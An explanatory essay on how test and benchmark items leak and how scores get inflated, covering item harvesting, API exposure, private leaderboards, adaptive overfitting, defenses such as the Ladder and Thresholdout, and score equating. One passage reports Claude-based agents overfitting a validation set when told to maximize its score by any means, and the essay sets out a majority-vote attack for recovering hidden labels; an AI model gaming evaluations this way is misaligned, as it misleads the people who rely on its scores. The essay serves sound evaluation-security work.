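### How quickly a pool leaks

People who take a test in order to remember its items and pass them on are known as harvesters. Suppose that a pool has 1,000 items and that each harvester remembers a random 30. The chance that one harvester misses a particular item is 0.97. If the harvesters' selections are independent, the chance that all *k* of them miss it is 0.97^k, so the share of the pool they have exposed is

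1 − 0.97^k.

This comes to about 78 percent for 50 harvesters. A new candidate who studied their list would have seen 23 or 24 of the 30 items on an average form. If this candidate would normally get 60 percent right, the score would rise to about 91 percent.

The formula assumes all items are equally likely to appear. If an adaptive test with a 20 percent cap uses only 150 of its 1,000 items, each harvester sees a fifth of those 150. The table shows how much of the next candidate's test the group would know, on average, if each member remembered all 30 items on their test.

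| Harvesters | All 1,000 items used equally | Only 150 items used, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 20% |
| 5 | 14% | 67% |
| 10 | 26% | 89% |
| 20 | 46% | 99% |
| 50 | 78% | nearly 100% |

A larger pool slows the leak in proportion to its size. With 10,000 items used equally often, it would take about 500 harvesters to expose 78 percent of them. Adding items that the selection rule never picks would not slow the leak.

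Kaplan, a test-preparation company, carried out such a harvest in 1994. ETS had introduced an adaptive version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), the admissions test for many American graduate schools, in November 1993. *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997), the court opinion in the lawsuit that followed, describes the events. ETS used one pool of questions until the beginning of October 1994, when it switched to a second. Kaplan sent 22 employees to take the test, 18 of them after the switch, and compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use. It gave the list to ETS in December. ETS suspended the test for the last week of that month, began rotating several pools in January, and offered the test on fewer days for much of 1995.

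Kaplan estimated that its employees had collected 70 to 80 percent of the questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994). If 200 questions were 75 percent of the pool, the pool had about 270. By the earlier formula, 18 people could have exposed that much by each remembering only 20 random questions. They probably had to remember more because their tests overlapped heavily, but that overlap also made the leak more useful to a cheat. *ETS and Test Cheating*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns for testing reform, reports that the president of ETS conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorizers could have given a later candidate a substantial advantage.

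Kaplan had the money to organize the collection of test items and a commercial interest in discrediting the new test, so the episode does not show how much ordinary candidates were sharing. ETS said at the time that it had no evidence of compromised results. But a year before the launch, one of its test designers had written that "no amount of exposure control" could rule out an organized group memorizing the items and sharing them, according to court documents that FairTest quotes.

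ETS sued Kaplan for copying its questions. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reported that Kaplan paid $150,000 to settle and agreed not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again. Legal action works best against companies that are easy to find and have a reputation to protect. GRE questions began to appear on websites in Asia around 2002, according to The Harvard Crimson, and ETS spent four years and $12 million revising the test before abandoning the revision because there were too few testing places.

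After the 1994 leak, ETS also studied how to detect suspicious patterns of answers. One check uses item response theory to predict how many candidates should get each item right. If the prediction for a hard item is 27 percent but a fifth of candidates have memorized the answer, about 42 percent will get it right. In a sample of 500, the standard error is about 2 points, so the program would almost certainly notice the change. But if only 2 percent have memorized the answer, the figure rises by only 1.5 points, which the program can't distinguish from chance. A program can also look for individuals who answer hard items correctly within seconds but fail easier ones. Such checks detect widespread leaks better than small ones, and they usually detect a leak only after some people have benefited.

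### Testing a model on its provider's servers

Most outside evaluators test a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), which sends each question to the provider's computers and returns the answer. A full run therefore gives the provider the text of every item. The harvesting formula treats such a run as a single test taker who remembers all 1,000 items. With human harvesters who remember 30 items each, it would take about 227 attempts to leave only one item unexposed, on average.

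A provider that receives test items does not necessarily train on them, since a person or an automated process would still have to store the prompts and add them to the training data. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many benchmark items OpenAI could have trained on from studies in ChatGPT's first year. It examined 212 studies that had tested OpenAI's models. Ninety had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on users' content, and these had submitted about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks. OpenAI's terms excluded data sent through the API from training. Outsiders could not see which samples, if any, OpenAI did train on.

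Keeping the answer key private does not fully protect a test. Balloccu and colleagues point out that evaluators usually send the questions with task instructions, and that training on such material can improve a model's performance even without the answers. A provider that wanted to filter out the leaked items would struggle to find them all, because evaluators often reword or shorten them.

An evaluator can reduce exposure by sending each provider only a sample of the pool. A form of 200 items drawn from 2,000 exposes a tenth of the pool per run, but shorter forms have larger sampling error. If each round uses a new random form, exposure follows the harvesting formula, and the provider would have received about 65 percent of the pool after ten rounds.

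Another safeguard is an agreement that the provider will not keep the prompts. The ARC Prize Foundation requires one from every provider it tests on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to require reasoning about unfamiliar problems. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models and 120 fully private ones for the final scoring of a competition. The foundation's testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, says that tasks may leak to a limited extent over time, and that this is partly why the foundation releases new versions about once a year. The foundation also turns off web search during tests, because a model's searches could put the text of a task on the web.

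The foundation looks for leaks by comparing each model's scores on public and semi-private tasks. Models can train on the public tasks, which can raise their scores there. If the gap between the two scores shrinks over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked too. This check has limits similar to those of the checks on human tests. With 120 tasks and a score of 50 percent, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a small change in one model's results may be due to chance. The gap also shrinks when a model gets nearly everything right on both sets, even if nothing has leaked.

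No-retention agreements depend on the provider's conduct, technical systems and continued willingness to offer them. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days on its new model, Claude Fable 5. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and allowed no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on the model under those terms, as *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explained that the company needed the data to detect misuse spread over many sessions, and that it had never trained on enterprise customers' data without permission. The rule had interfered with a safeguard for benchmarks even though nobody had tried to obtain the test items. Anthropic restored zero retention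 for eligible customers while it built a system that lets them store the monitoring data themselves.

Evaluators can avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers. This is easy when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. But developers of commercial models rarely share their weights, which are among their most valuable secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this a mutual privacy problem, because each side needs something the other wants to keep private. *TRUCE* (2024) considers giving both the model and the benchmark to a third party, but then both sides must trust the third party not to leak either.

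A secure enclave replaces much of that trust with hardware. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which the evaluator and the developer first request a signed fingerprint of the software the chip is running. If it matches the software they agreed on, the evaluator sends the prompts and the developer sends the weights, both encrypted. The software runs the test, releases the results to the parties entitled to them, and shuts down. The scores may still reveal something about the items if the developer can request many runs.

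Trask and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had processed. The method assumes that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company do not collude, and that the approved software cannot send out the prompts. The trial only partly met these conditions, because Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that verified the fingerprint, and some of its code remained closed to inspection. The evaluator knew about the closed code and accepted the arrangement. The trial is still a real advance over an ordinary API test. Its main burdens were legal agreements and code review, and the largest models would need enclaves that span many machines.

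### Private content and public design

Secrecy protects the items but makes it harder for outsiders to judge the test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (the questions, answer key and scoring rules) private and publishing its design. The design covers what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that its scores do measure it.

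Their model for this is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board, which owns the test, keeps the current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades, so a university can judge whether the test is useful without seeing those questions. The face recognition tests of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, work similarly. Companies submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on images that it keeps secret, often even after the test. It then publishes detailed reports that include differences in error rates between demographic groups.

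Ideally, outsiders could check a benchmark's results while its questions stayed secret, and two AI examples each achieve about half of this. HELM, a Stanford benchmark with 42 test scenarios, publishes nearly all of its prompts, outputs and scoring code, apart from some medical items that it withholds to protect patients. Anybody can check its results, but developers can also train on its questions. SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the data company Scale AI, keeps its questions private and excludes models that may already have been exposed to them through an API. It describes its methods in general terms, but outsiders cannot reproduce a score or examine the questions a model got wrong.

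The boundary between content and design is less clear than the proposal suggests. Truong and colleagues count scoring rules as content and criticize Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, for using a known rating formula that developers can exploit. Elsewhere, though, they list scoring criteria among the things a benchmark should disclose. Both positions have some merit. The medical experiment described earlier recovered about a third of its loss by changing how points were combined, so readers who don't know the scoring rule may badly misunderstand a score. But a developer who knows it can look for the easiest way to gain points.

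### Trusting a private benchmark

Scale AI also sells training data to some of the companies whose models it ranks. Bansal and Maini (2025) argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that such a firm has an incentive to design tests that suit its clients, and that its rankings could favor them even if everybody acts honestly. They simulated two firms that each sell training data and run a leaderboard, using GPT-4o in place of one firm's experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of the other's. GPT-4o and Claude each answered the same 10,000 instructions, and the researchers fine-tuned a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged both fine-tuned models' answers to 805 new queries.

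The model trained on GPT-4o's answers won 51 percent of the comparisons when GPT-4o was the judge, but only 39 percent when Claude was. Its rating on Chatbot Arena's scale fell from 1003 to 959, a difference large enough to matter in public rankings. No test questions had leaked, so better security would not have helped. The effect may differ in size for human experts, since language models are known to favor their own writing. Bansal and Maini saw no such bias in the actual SEAL rankings. They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and separate the people who produce training data from those who judge models.

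The ARC Prize Foundation has rules of this kind. It accepts donations from AI companies but publishes the donors' names and gives them no access to private tasks. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about testing its models, and three outside academics review the methods. These rules are reassuring, though outsiders still have to take much of them on trust.

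Cryptography can slightly reduce the need for that trust. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests that the owner of a private benchmark could publish a hash, a short code computed from the whole dataset. If the owner later changed even one question, the dataset would no longer match the hash, so an auditor could confirm that two models had been given the same test. The auditor could not tell from the hash whether the questions are fair or the answer key is correct.

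Advocates of full openness consider this inadequate. As Truong and colleagues summarize their view, any hidden part of a benchmark can conceal bias and favors those with privileged access, so evaluators should publish everything and deal with contamination by adding new items. Open items also let outsiders find mistakes, such as the mislabeled questions in MMLU. Another argument, from the debate about human tests, is that if some candidates will get hold of old questions anyway, publishing them at least gives everybody the same chance to study them. FairTest reports that this was one reason New York extended its disclosure rules to some adaptive tests.

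The main objection to openness is its cost. Education Week reported in 1990 that the owner of the Medical College Admission Test argued disclosure would force it to write an expensive new test for every sitting and would eventually use up the supply of usable questions. A federal judge ruled that the disclosure requirement conflicted with copyright law. The objection is weaker for AI benchmarks whose items a computer can generate and check cheaply than for those that need experts to write each question.

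Supporters of full secrecy believe that models can memorize so much that secrecy must take priority over reproducibility. They could also argue that developers can use a published design to decide what to train for. ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the puzzle test, has a public game format and private tasks. When Anthropic's Opus 5 made a large gain on it in 2026, The Decoder considered targeted training data and reinforcement learning plausible causes, though Anthropic had not explained the result. If that is right, Anthropic trained the model for the format without seeing the private tasks. Hiding the format too would have made this harder, but nobody outside the foundation that runs the test could then have judged what the score meant.

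## How repeated scoring reveals a hidden test

Keeping a test's items secret does not fully protect it, because every score reveals some information about the answers. Suppose participants in a competition must label 4,000 photographs as good or bad, and the correct labels are hidden. They upload a list of labels and see what share they got right. A participant who changes one label and uploads the list again can tell from the new score whether the change was correct. By repeating this for each photograph, the participant can learn every label in 4,001 uploads, including the first, and then score 100 percent without looking at any of the photographs.

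Developers commonly test a model, look at its score, change something and test again. Over many rounds, they may fit the model to the particular items in the test. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting, because each attempt depends on the scores of earlier ones. It inflates scores even if nobody has leaked an item.

### A majority-vote attack

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that gains more from a few submissions and still works if the scores are rounded. The attacker uploads *k* random lists of labels, keeps those that score above 50 percent, and labels each photograph in a final list by majority vote of the kept lists.

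A random list gets half of *n* photographs right on average, and its accuracy has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The lists that beat 50 percent do so by an average of about 0.8 standard deviations, so their average accuracy is about 1/2 + 0.4/√n, or 50.6 percent for 4,000 photographs.

This small advantage adds up when many lists vote. About k/2 lists are kept, and each votes for the correct label of a given photograph with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. The correct label therefore has an expected lead of 0.4k/√n votes, while chance gives the lead a standard deviation of √(k/2). The expected lead is about 0.56√(k/n) standard deviations. If *k* is much smaller than *n*, the final list's accuracy is roughly

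1/2 + 0.23√(k/n).

The false gain doubles when the number of submissions quadruples, and halves when the number of items does. The table gives the final list's expected score, calculated with the normal distribution where the short formula is too rough.

| Submissions | 400 items | 4,000 items | 40,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 54% | 51% |
| 400 | 71% | 57% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 81% | 61% | 54% |
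| 4,000 | 96% | 71% | 57% |

The best of 1,000 random lists would score only about 52.6 percent on 4,000 items. Most of the gain comes from combining information from many scores.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted toward the public leaderboard. The final list of guesses scored well above 50 percent on those 4,000 and about 50 percent on the other 8,000. The attacker did not have to know which labels counted. Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places, which did not hinder the attack. To interfere much, rounding would have to be about as coarse as 1/√n, where n is the number of labels that counted, or 1.6 percentage points here.

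The usual margins of error do not cover this attack, because they assume that developers choose all their models before seeing any scores. Under that assumption, the scores of 1,000 models on 4,000 items are all within 3.6 points of the truth with 95 percent probability. The attack produces an error of 11 points with the same number of submissions, because its final list depends on the earlier scores. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the guarantee for an ordinary holdout is exponentially worse in *k*, the number of models scored, when the choices are adaptive.

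### Returning less information

The simplest defense is to limit submissions, but the limit has to be strict. To keep the attack's gain below 2 points on a 4,000-item test, an organizer could allow only about 32 submissions. Participants can also get around a limit by opening more accounts.

Another option is to add random noise to each score. A little noise has a limited effect, because the attacker's vote averages it out. Noise as large as the chance variation in a random list's score, about 0.8 points for 4,000 items, reduces the attacker's gain by only 30 percent. More carefully designed noise works better. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that such methods support quadratically more queries than an ordinary holdout in the worst case.

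Scoring each submission on a random part of the pool also slows the attack. If each score comes from a random tenth of the items, the attacker needs about ten times as many submissions for the same gain on the whole pool. Sampling doesn't stop the attack, because the scores still depend on the same pool.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. The developer has full access to a training set but can query the holdout only through the algorithm. For each query, such as a model's accuracy, the algorithm computes the answer on both sets. If the answers differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the training-set answer, so the developer learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout answer with noise added and deducts one from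 a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

The proof guarantees accurate answers even if the number of queries grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of overfitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size. A developer who mostly finds real patterns uses up little of this limit on overfitted queries.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. The simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a model. Measured on an ordinary holdout, the model's accuracy was over 63 percent. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, and the accuracy it returned stayed within its 4-point threshold of the true accuracy. When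 20 of the attributes did predict the label, the analyst still found a good model using Thresholdout.

Blum and Hardt's defense, the Ladder, compares each submission's score with the participant's best reported score. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score.

This works because the participant receives little information. With a margin of 5 points, the reported score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions there are. The timing and size of those improvements describe the whole history of feedback, so relatively few histories are possible, and each leads a given participant to only one final model. If the test is large enough to score all of those possible models accurately, it will score the actual one accurately.

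Blum and Hardt proved that the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever the participant does. With ordinary scores, the error can grow as √(k/n). They also proved that no method can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n). Earlier results on how hard it is to answer many adaptive queries don't rule out the Ladder's guarantee, because the Ladder doesn't try to score every submission accurately.

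Before these methods, the only known general safeguard was to collect a fresh holdout for every query that depended on earlier results. The table compares how many items the proofs require to keep errors within 5 points with 95 percent probability.

| Method | 1,000 submissions | 100,000 submissions | Scores covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, all models chosen in advance | 2,100 | 3,000 | All |
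| Fresh test for each submission | 2.1 million | 300 million | All |
| Thresholdout, fewer than 10 overfitted queries | 70 million | 98 million | All |
| Ladder, one participant | 350,000 | 480,000 | Best so far |

By these figures, fresh tests need fewer items than Thresholdout until there are roughly 30,000 submissions. But the proven bounds are very conservative, and Dwork and colleagues say that their constants are not meant for direct use. Their experiment worked with a holdout of 10,000. Growth rates are a more useful comparison. The number of items required grows almost in proportion to the number of submissions for fresh tests, but only logarithmically for the other methods.

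Stricter limits on feedback can make the guarantees practical. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used a version of the Ladder that reveals only whether a model beat the previous best. They allowed 50 submissions and stopped after seven improvements. The seventh improvement can then follow about 14 million possible feedback histories, few enough for a test of 5,000 items to guarantee an error below 4.7 points.

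Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. Only a few teams in the top ten traded places. The Ladder's main weakness is that a participant with several accounts gets a separate history for each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee that requires the number of items to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Organizers could instead run one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard, which Blum and Hardt say does not rely on participants having only one account.

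### How much overfitting happened in practice

Deliberate attacks on a hidden test succeed easily, but ordinary repeated scoring seems to have done little harm to the popular image-recognition benchmarks. By 2019, researchers had reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, by following the original procedures. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), accuracy on the new sets fell by 11 to 14 percent for ImageNet and 3 to 15 percent for CIFAR-10, but adaptive overfitting explained little of the drop. The new images seem to have differed somewhat from the old ones.

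Models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too, which is evidence that adaptive overfitting did not cause the drops. If it had, newer models should have lost more of their advantage, because their developers had more earlier scores to learn from.

Roelofs and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2019 from over a hundred Kaggle competitions. Kaggle shows participants their scores on one part of the test during a competition and uses another part for the final ranking. The public scores predicted the final ones well, even in some competitions with thousands of teams. This evidence is stronger in one respect, because both parts came from the same data and differences between old and new images could not affect the comparison.

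Researchers have suggested several reasons for the good results, and each may be partly right. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so the scores of a thousand models provide much less information about a test than the scores of a thousand random answer lists would. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that overfitting is harder when each item has many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so a random guess is almost always wrong. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers who care only whether a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

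Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had AI agents based on Claude develop models for eight tasks, for up to several hundred rounds, with only validation scores as feedback. Scores on a separate holdout set improved along with the validation scores. The researchers then gave a description of the method to a new agent that had the training data but no access to the validation set. With a description of 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, the new agent matched the original model in 38 of 41 cases. A description that short can't capture the peculiarities of thousands of test items. Agents that learned only whether they had beaten their previous best did at least as well as those that saw full scores.

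The same agents overfitted when the researchers gave them the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the holdout result. But the experiment changed both the instructions and the access to data, so it doesn't show what an agent with those instructions would do if it saw only scores. Such an agent could easily write the majority-vote attack.

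*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) did find at least some overfitting in about 40 percent of the automated searches for the best training settings that it examined. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* notes that no earlier study had isolated the effect of tuning every competing model on the test set. The historical record is reassuring about ordinary development, but it offers little evidence about developers who set out to exploit the scores.

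### Private variants at Chatbot Arena

A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions and publishing only the best. The questions on Chatbot Arena, a vote-based leaderboard (later LMArena, then Arena), change constantly, so developers cannot memorize them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta still tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Companies could see the results and leave the weaker variants unpublished. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also had models on the leaderboard.

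Every rating contains some random error, and the highest of many ratings is likely to be too high. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. If a company tested 27 identical copies with errors of that size, the highest rating would be about 21 points too high on average.

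In practice, the variants differ, so picking the one with the highest score also helps find a better model. Two different versions of another model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the study. It said that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also objected to a simulation that suggested gains of 50 to 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread between variants themselves. LMArena estimated that the boost was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and would disappear as new votes came in.

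The operators are right about the simulation, and its two headline figures are also hard to reconcile, since it gives a boost of about 100 points from 10 variants but only about 50 from 20. But the operators' own estimate, a boost of 11 points from 50 tests, supports the basic criticism. One would expect a boost of that size if each rating had a standard error of about 5 points, so the two sides mostly disagree about how precise the ratings are. Overlapping margins of error do not remove the bias either, because a company that always publishes the higher of two scores from equally good models will publish scores that are too high on average.

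Collecting new votes corrects for a lucky score, but not for a model tailored to the voters. Meta tested a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference, and the operators said Meta "should have made it clearer" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, but helped little on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show an equal gain on the live leaderboard. It does show that a model can improve on Arena-style questions without improving much elsewhere.

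Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every result and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. In May 2025, LMArena instead began to mark a model's rating as provisional if its developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. The rating stayed provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes after release. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* applied a similar rule to any model tested privately and then released, but did not state a number of votes. For models that Arena lists at launch under its early-release scheme, developers must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release.

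These rules address much of the luck and the confusion over Llama 4, but they don't limit how much a developer can learn from private tests. The more recent *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still allows developers to test multiple variants, with no fixed cap, and get the results privately. Arena also has a financial interest in its relations with developers. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

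### Training against a hidden scorer

Reinforcement learning uses far more scores than a leaderboard does. The Kaggle photo competition had 1,830 submissions from 200 teams, while each medical training run described earlier scored 153,600 responses. With that many submissions to a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, the majority-vote attack would have recovered all but about one of the labels. The comparison is loose because a training score covers one response to one prompt, while a leaderboard score covers a full set of answers.

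The training method also resembles the attack. Whether or not the developer wants to exploit the scorer, each update moves the policy toward the responses that scored best, much as the attacker's vote moves the final list toward the lists that scored better.

A larger test helps less here than on a leaderboard. The majority-vote attack exploits chance differences between the test and the domain, and these differences shrink as the number of items grows. A reward model or grader also makes the systematic errors described earlier, and new prompts don't remove those errors if the same grader scores the responses.

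The defenses are also hard to transfer to reinforcement learning. Bertran and colleagues' agents could work with one bit of feedback per finished model because they already had extensive knowledge of machine learning and could train each model on separate data. In reinforcement learning, the scores are the training signal, so a Ladder that reported a score only when a response beat the previous best would give the policy almost nothing to learn from. Hidden software tests used as rewards present the same problem, since each pass or failure that the policy learns from also reveals a little about what the tests check.

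## Replacing items and keeping scores comparable

The longer an item stays in use, the more people see it and the more they can learn about it from scores. Rotating items limits both, but two forms of a test are almost never equally hard. In a teaching module on equating, Kolen (1988) imagines two students who took different forms of a college admissions test. The student with the higher score may know more or may have had an easier form. Equating adjusts the scores for differences in difficulty between the forms.

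### Linking two forms through repeated items

Equating requires some prior knowledge of the test items. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal, 2013) gives the example of fifth-graders in Chicago who take an entirely new mathematics test in 2011 and another in 2012. If nobody has answered any of the items before, a higher average in 2012 could mean that the pupils improved or that the test was easier, and no analysis of the scores can separate the two explanations. The testing agency can solve this by trying out the 2012 items on other pupils first, or by repeating some of the 2011 items as anchor items. Neal reports that in many modern programs, a fifth or more of the items on each form come from the previous year's form.

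Suppose each form has 100 items, 20 of them anchors, and the average score is 60 percent in both years. On the anchors alone, the average rises from 60 percent to 66 percent in 2012. The 2012 pupils were therefore stronger, and the other 80 items must have been harder than the ones they replaced, or the overall average would have risen too.

Item response theory turns this comparison into a correction. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, all items have the same discrimination, so the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the pupil's ability and the item's difficulty. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes nothing, which leaves the analyst free to choose the zero point. Equating then takes four steps:

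1. Fit the model to the 2011 answers, with the average ability of the 2011 pupils set to zero. The anchors have an average difficulty of −0.40.
2. Fit the model to the 2012 answers separately, with the average ability of the 2012 pupils set to zero. The same anchors now have an average difficulty of −0.65.
3. Subtract one average from the other. The items haven't changed, so the difference of 0.25 must come from the zero points. The 2012 pupils are 0.25 more able on average.
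4. Add 0.25 to every ability and difficulty from 2012. A new item with a difficulty of 0.10 moves to 0.35 on the 2011 scale, and it can serve as an anchor in 2013.

raschmeas.info's *Linking and Equating* (2014) compares this to converting Kelvin into Celsius. The two scales differ only in where they put zero, so one temperature measured on both is enough to convert all the others.

The method assumes that the anchors represent the whole form. Neal quotes a standard textbook that says they should be a "mini-version" of it. If all the anchors were algebra items and only algebra teaching had improved, the analyst would credit the pupils with progress in geometry as well. The method also assumes that an anchor is as hard in the second year as in the first for pupils of the same ability. If it has become easier for them, the analyst will mistake the change for a gain in ability.

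### How random error builds up

Item difficulty drifts even without coaching, for example when a topic comes up in the news or moves to a different point in the curriculum. Suppose the difficulties of 20 anchors drift independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their average then drifts by about 0.2/√20 = 0.045, and the link is off by that amount. If the pupils' abilities have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 2,000 pupils has a sampling error of 0.022, about half as large. Testing more pupils would reduce the sampling error but not the linking error.

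Measuring a long trend requires a chain of links, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add up, so five links with an error of 0.045 each have a combined error of √5 × 0.045 = 0.10. The 95 percent margin is about 0.2 in either direction. An error that large would shift a pupil's estimated chance of solving an item from 50 percent to 45 or 55 percent, and it could easily hide several years of slow progress.

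Some surveys have left linking error out of their published margins. Monseur and Berezner explain that PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, adds it to the sampling and measurement errors of its trends, while the organization behind TIMSS counted only the other two. Any set of anchors would give the same link if the Rasch model fit perfectly, but it never does, so the trend depends partly on which items repeat. PIRLS is a reading survey from the same organization as TIMSS. In *Estimating linking error in PIRLS*, Martin, Mullis and colleagues trace the error both to shifts in the common items and to changes in the rest of the item pool.

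The choice of statistical method also matters. Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever* compared 69 techniques on data from 1,000 real exams because specialists did not agree on which work best under which conditions. The researchers split each exam into two overlapping forms and assigned a group of candidates to each. This design tests random error well, but it can't show what happens when candidates have studied the anchors, because both groups had taken the same exam.

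A program can halve the random error in its links by using four times as many anchors, but more of next year's test will then already be in circulation. Writing new items as near copies of old ones also reduces this error, but Koretz and Béguin warn that doing so has a serious drawback when the stakes are high.

### What happens when the anchors leak

Suppose now that the pupils' mastery stays the same, but some teachers drill them on last year's paper and the anchors become 0.15 easier. If half of the pupils would normally solve an item, it becomes this much easier when only about 7 percent of all pupils have memorized the answer. The analyst sees easier anchors, concludes that the pupils are more able, and adds 0.15 to the whole scale. Using more anchors doesn't help, because if each one became 0.15 easier, the average of 320 is just as wrong as the average of 20.

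| Anchors | Random error, one link | Random error, five links | Bias, one link | Bias, five links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.045 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 0.022 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 320 | 0.011 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

The last column assumes that each year's new items become the next year's anchors and that teachers drill pupils on them in between. Random errors partly cancel along the chain, but the biases are all in the same direction, so they add up. After five links, pupils who had learned nothing extra would appear to have improved from a 50 percent to a 68 percent chance of correctly answering an item of fixed difficulty.

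The error also raises the scores of pupils who never saw the old paper. The equating treats the 80 new items as 0.15 harder than they are, so anyone who answers them correctly gets too much credit.

Analysts can look for anchor items whose difficulty has changed more than the others' and remove them from the link. This works if two or three items have leaked. But if all the anchors have become easier by the same amount, the data look exactly as they would if the pupils had improved. Koretz and Béguin therefore suggest that the same test include audit items, which are harder to coach.

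Anchor items are the easiest to target because they have to appear on more than one form. They should also resemble the whole form, which makes the problem worse because an old test is then a good guide to the new one.

Coaching can also distort an equated scale without any leak if old and new items share a format. Neal suspects that this happened with the regulation section of the US accountancy exam. The institute that runs the exam puts all scores on a common scale and says that a higher pass rate means candidates were better prepared. The pass rate rose from slightly more than 40 percent in 2005 to above 50 percent in 2010, although the section's content and format hardly changed. In 2011 the institute changed the computer format but not the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth. Neal thinks preparation companies had perfected strategies for the old format that stopped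 working in the new one.

This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Another section also changed its format and some of its content, and its pass rate fell by less than 1 percent. The institute announced the content changes more than a year in advance, so some well-prepared candidates may also have hurried to take the old version.

### Rewards that need only ranks

A program that never had to compare scores across years could replace every item each year. *Pay for Percentile* (Barlevy and Neal, 2011) presents a bonus scheme for teachers that doesn't need such comparisons. For each pupil, the school authority forms a comparison group of pupils who started the year at the same level in similar classrooms. At the end of the year, all the pupils take the same new test, and each gets a percentile rank within the group. The authority adds up the ranks of each teacher's pupils and pays a bonus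 in proportion to the total.

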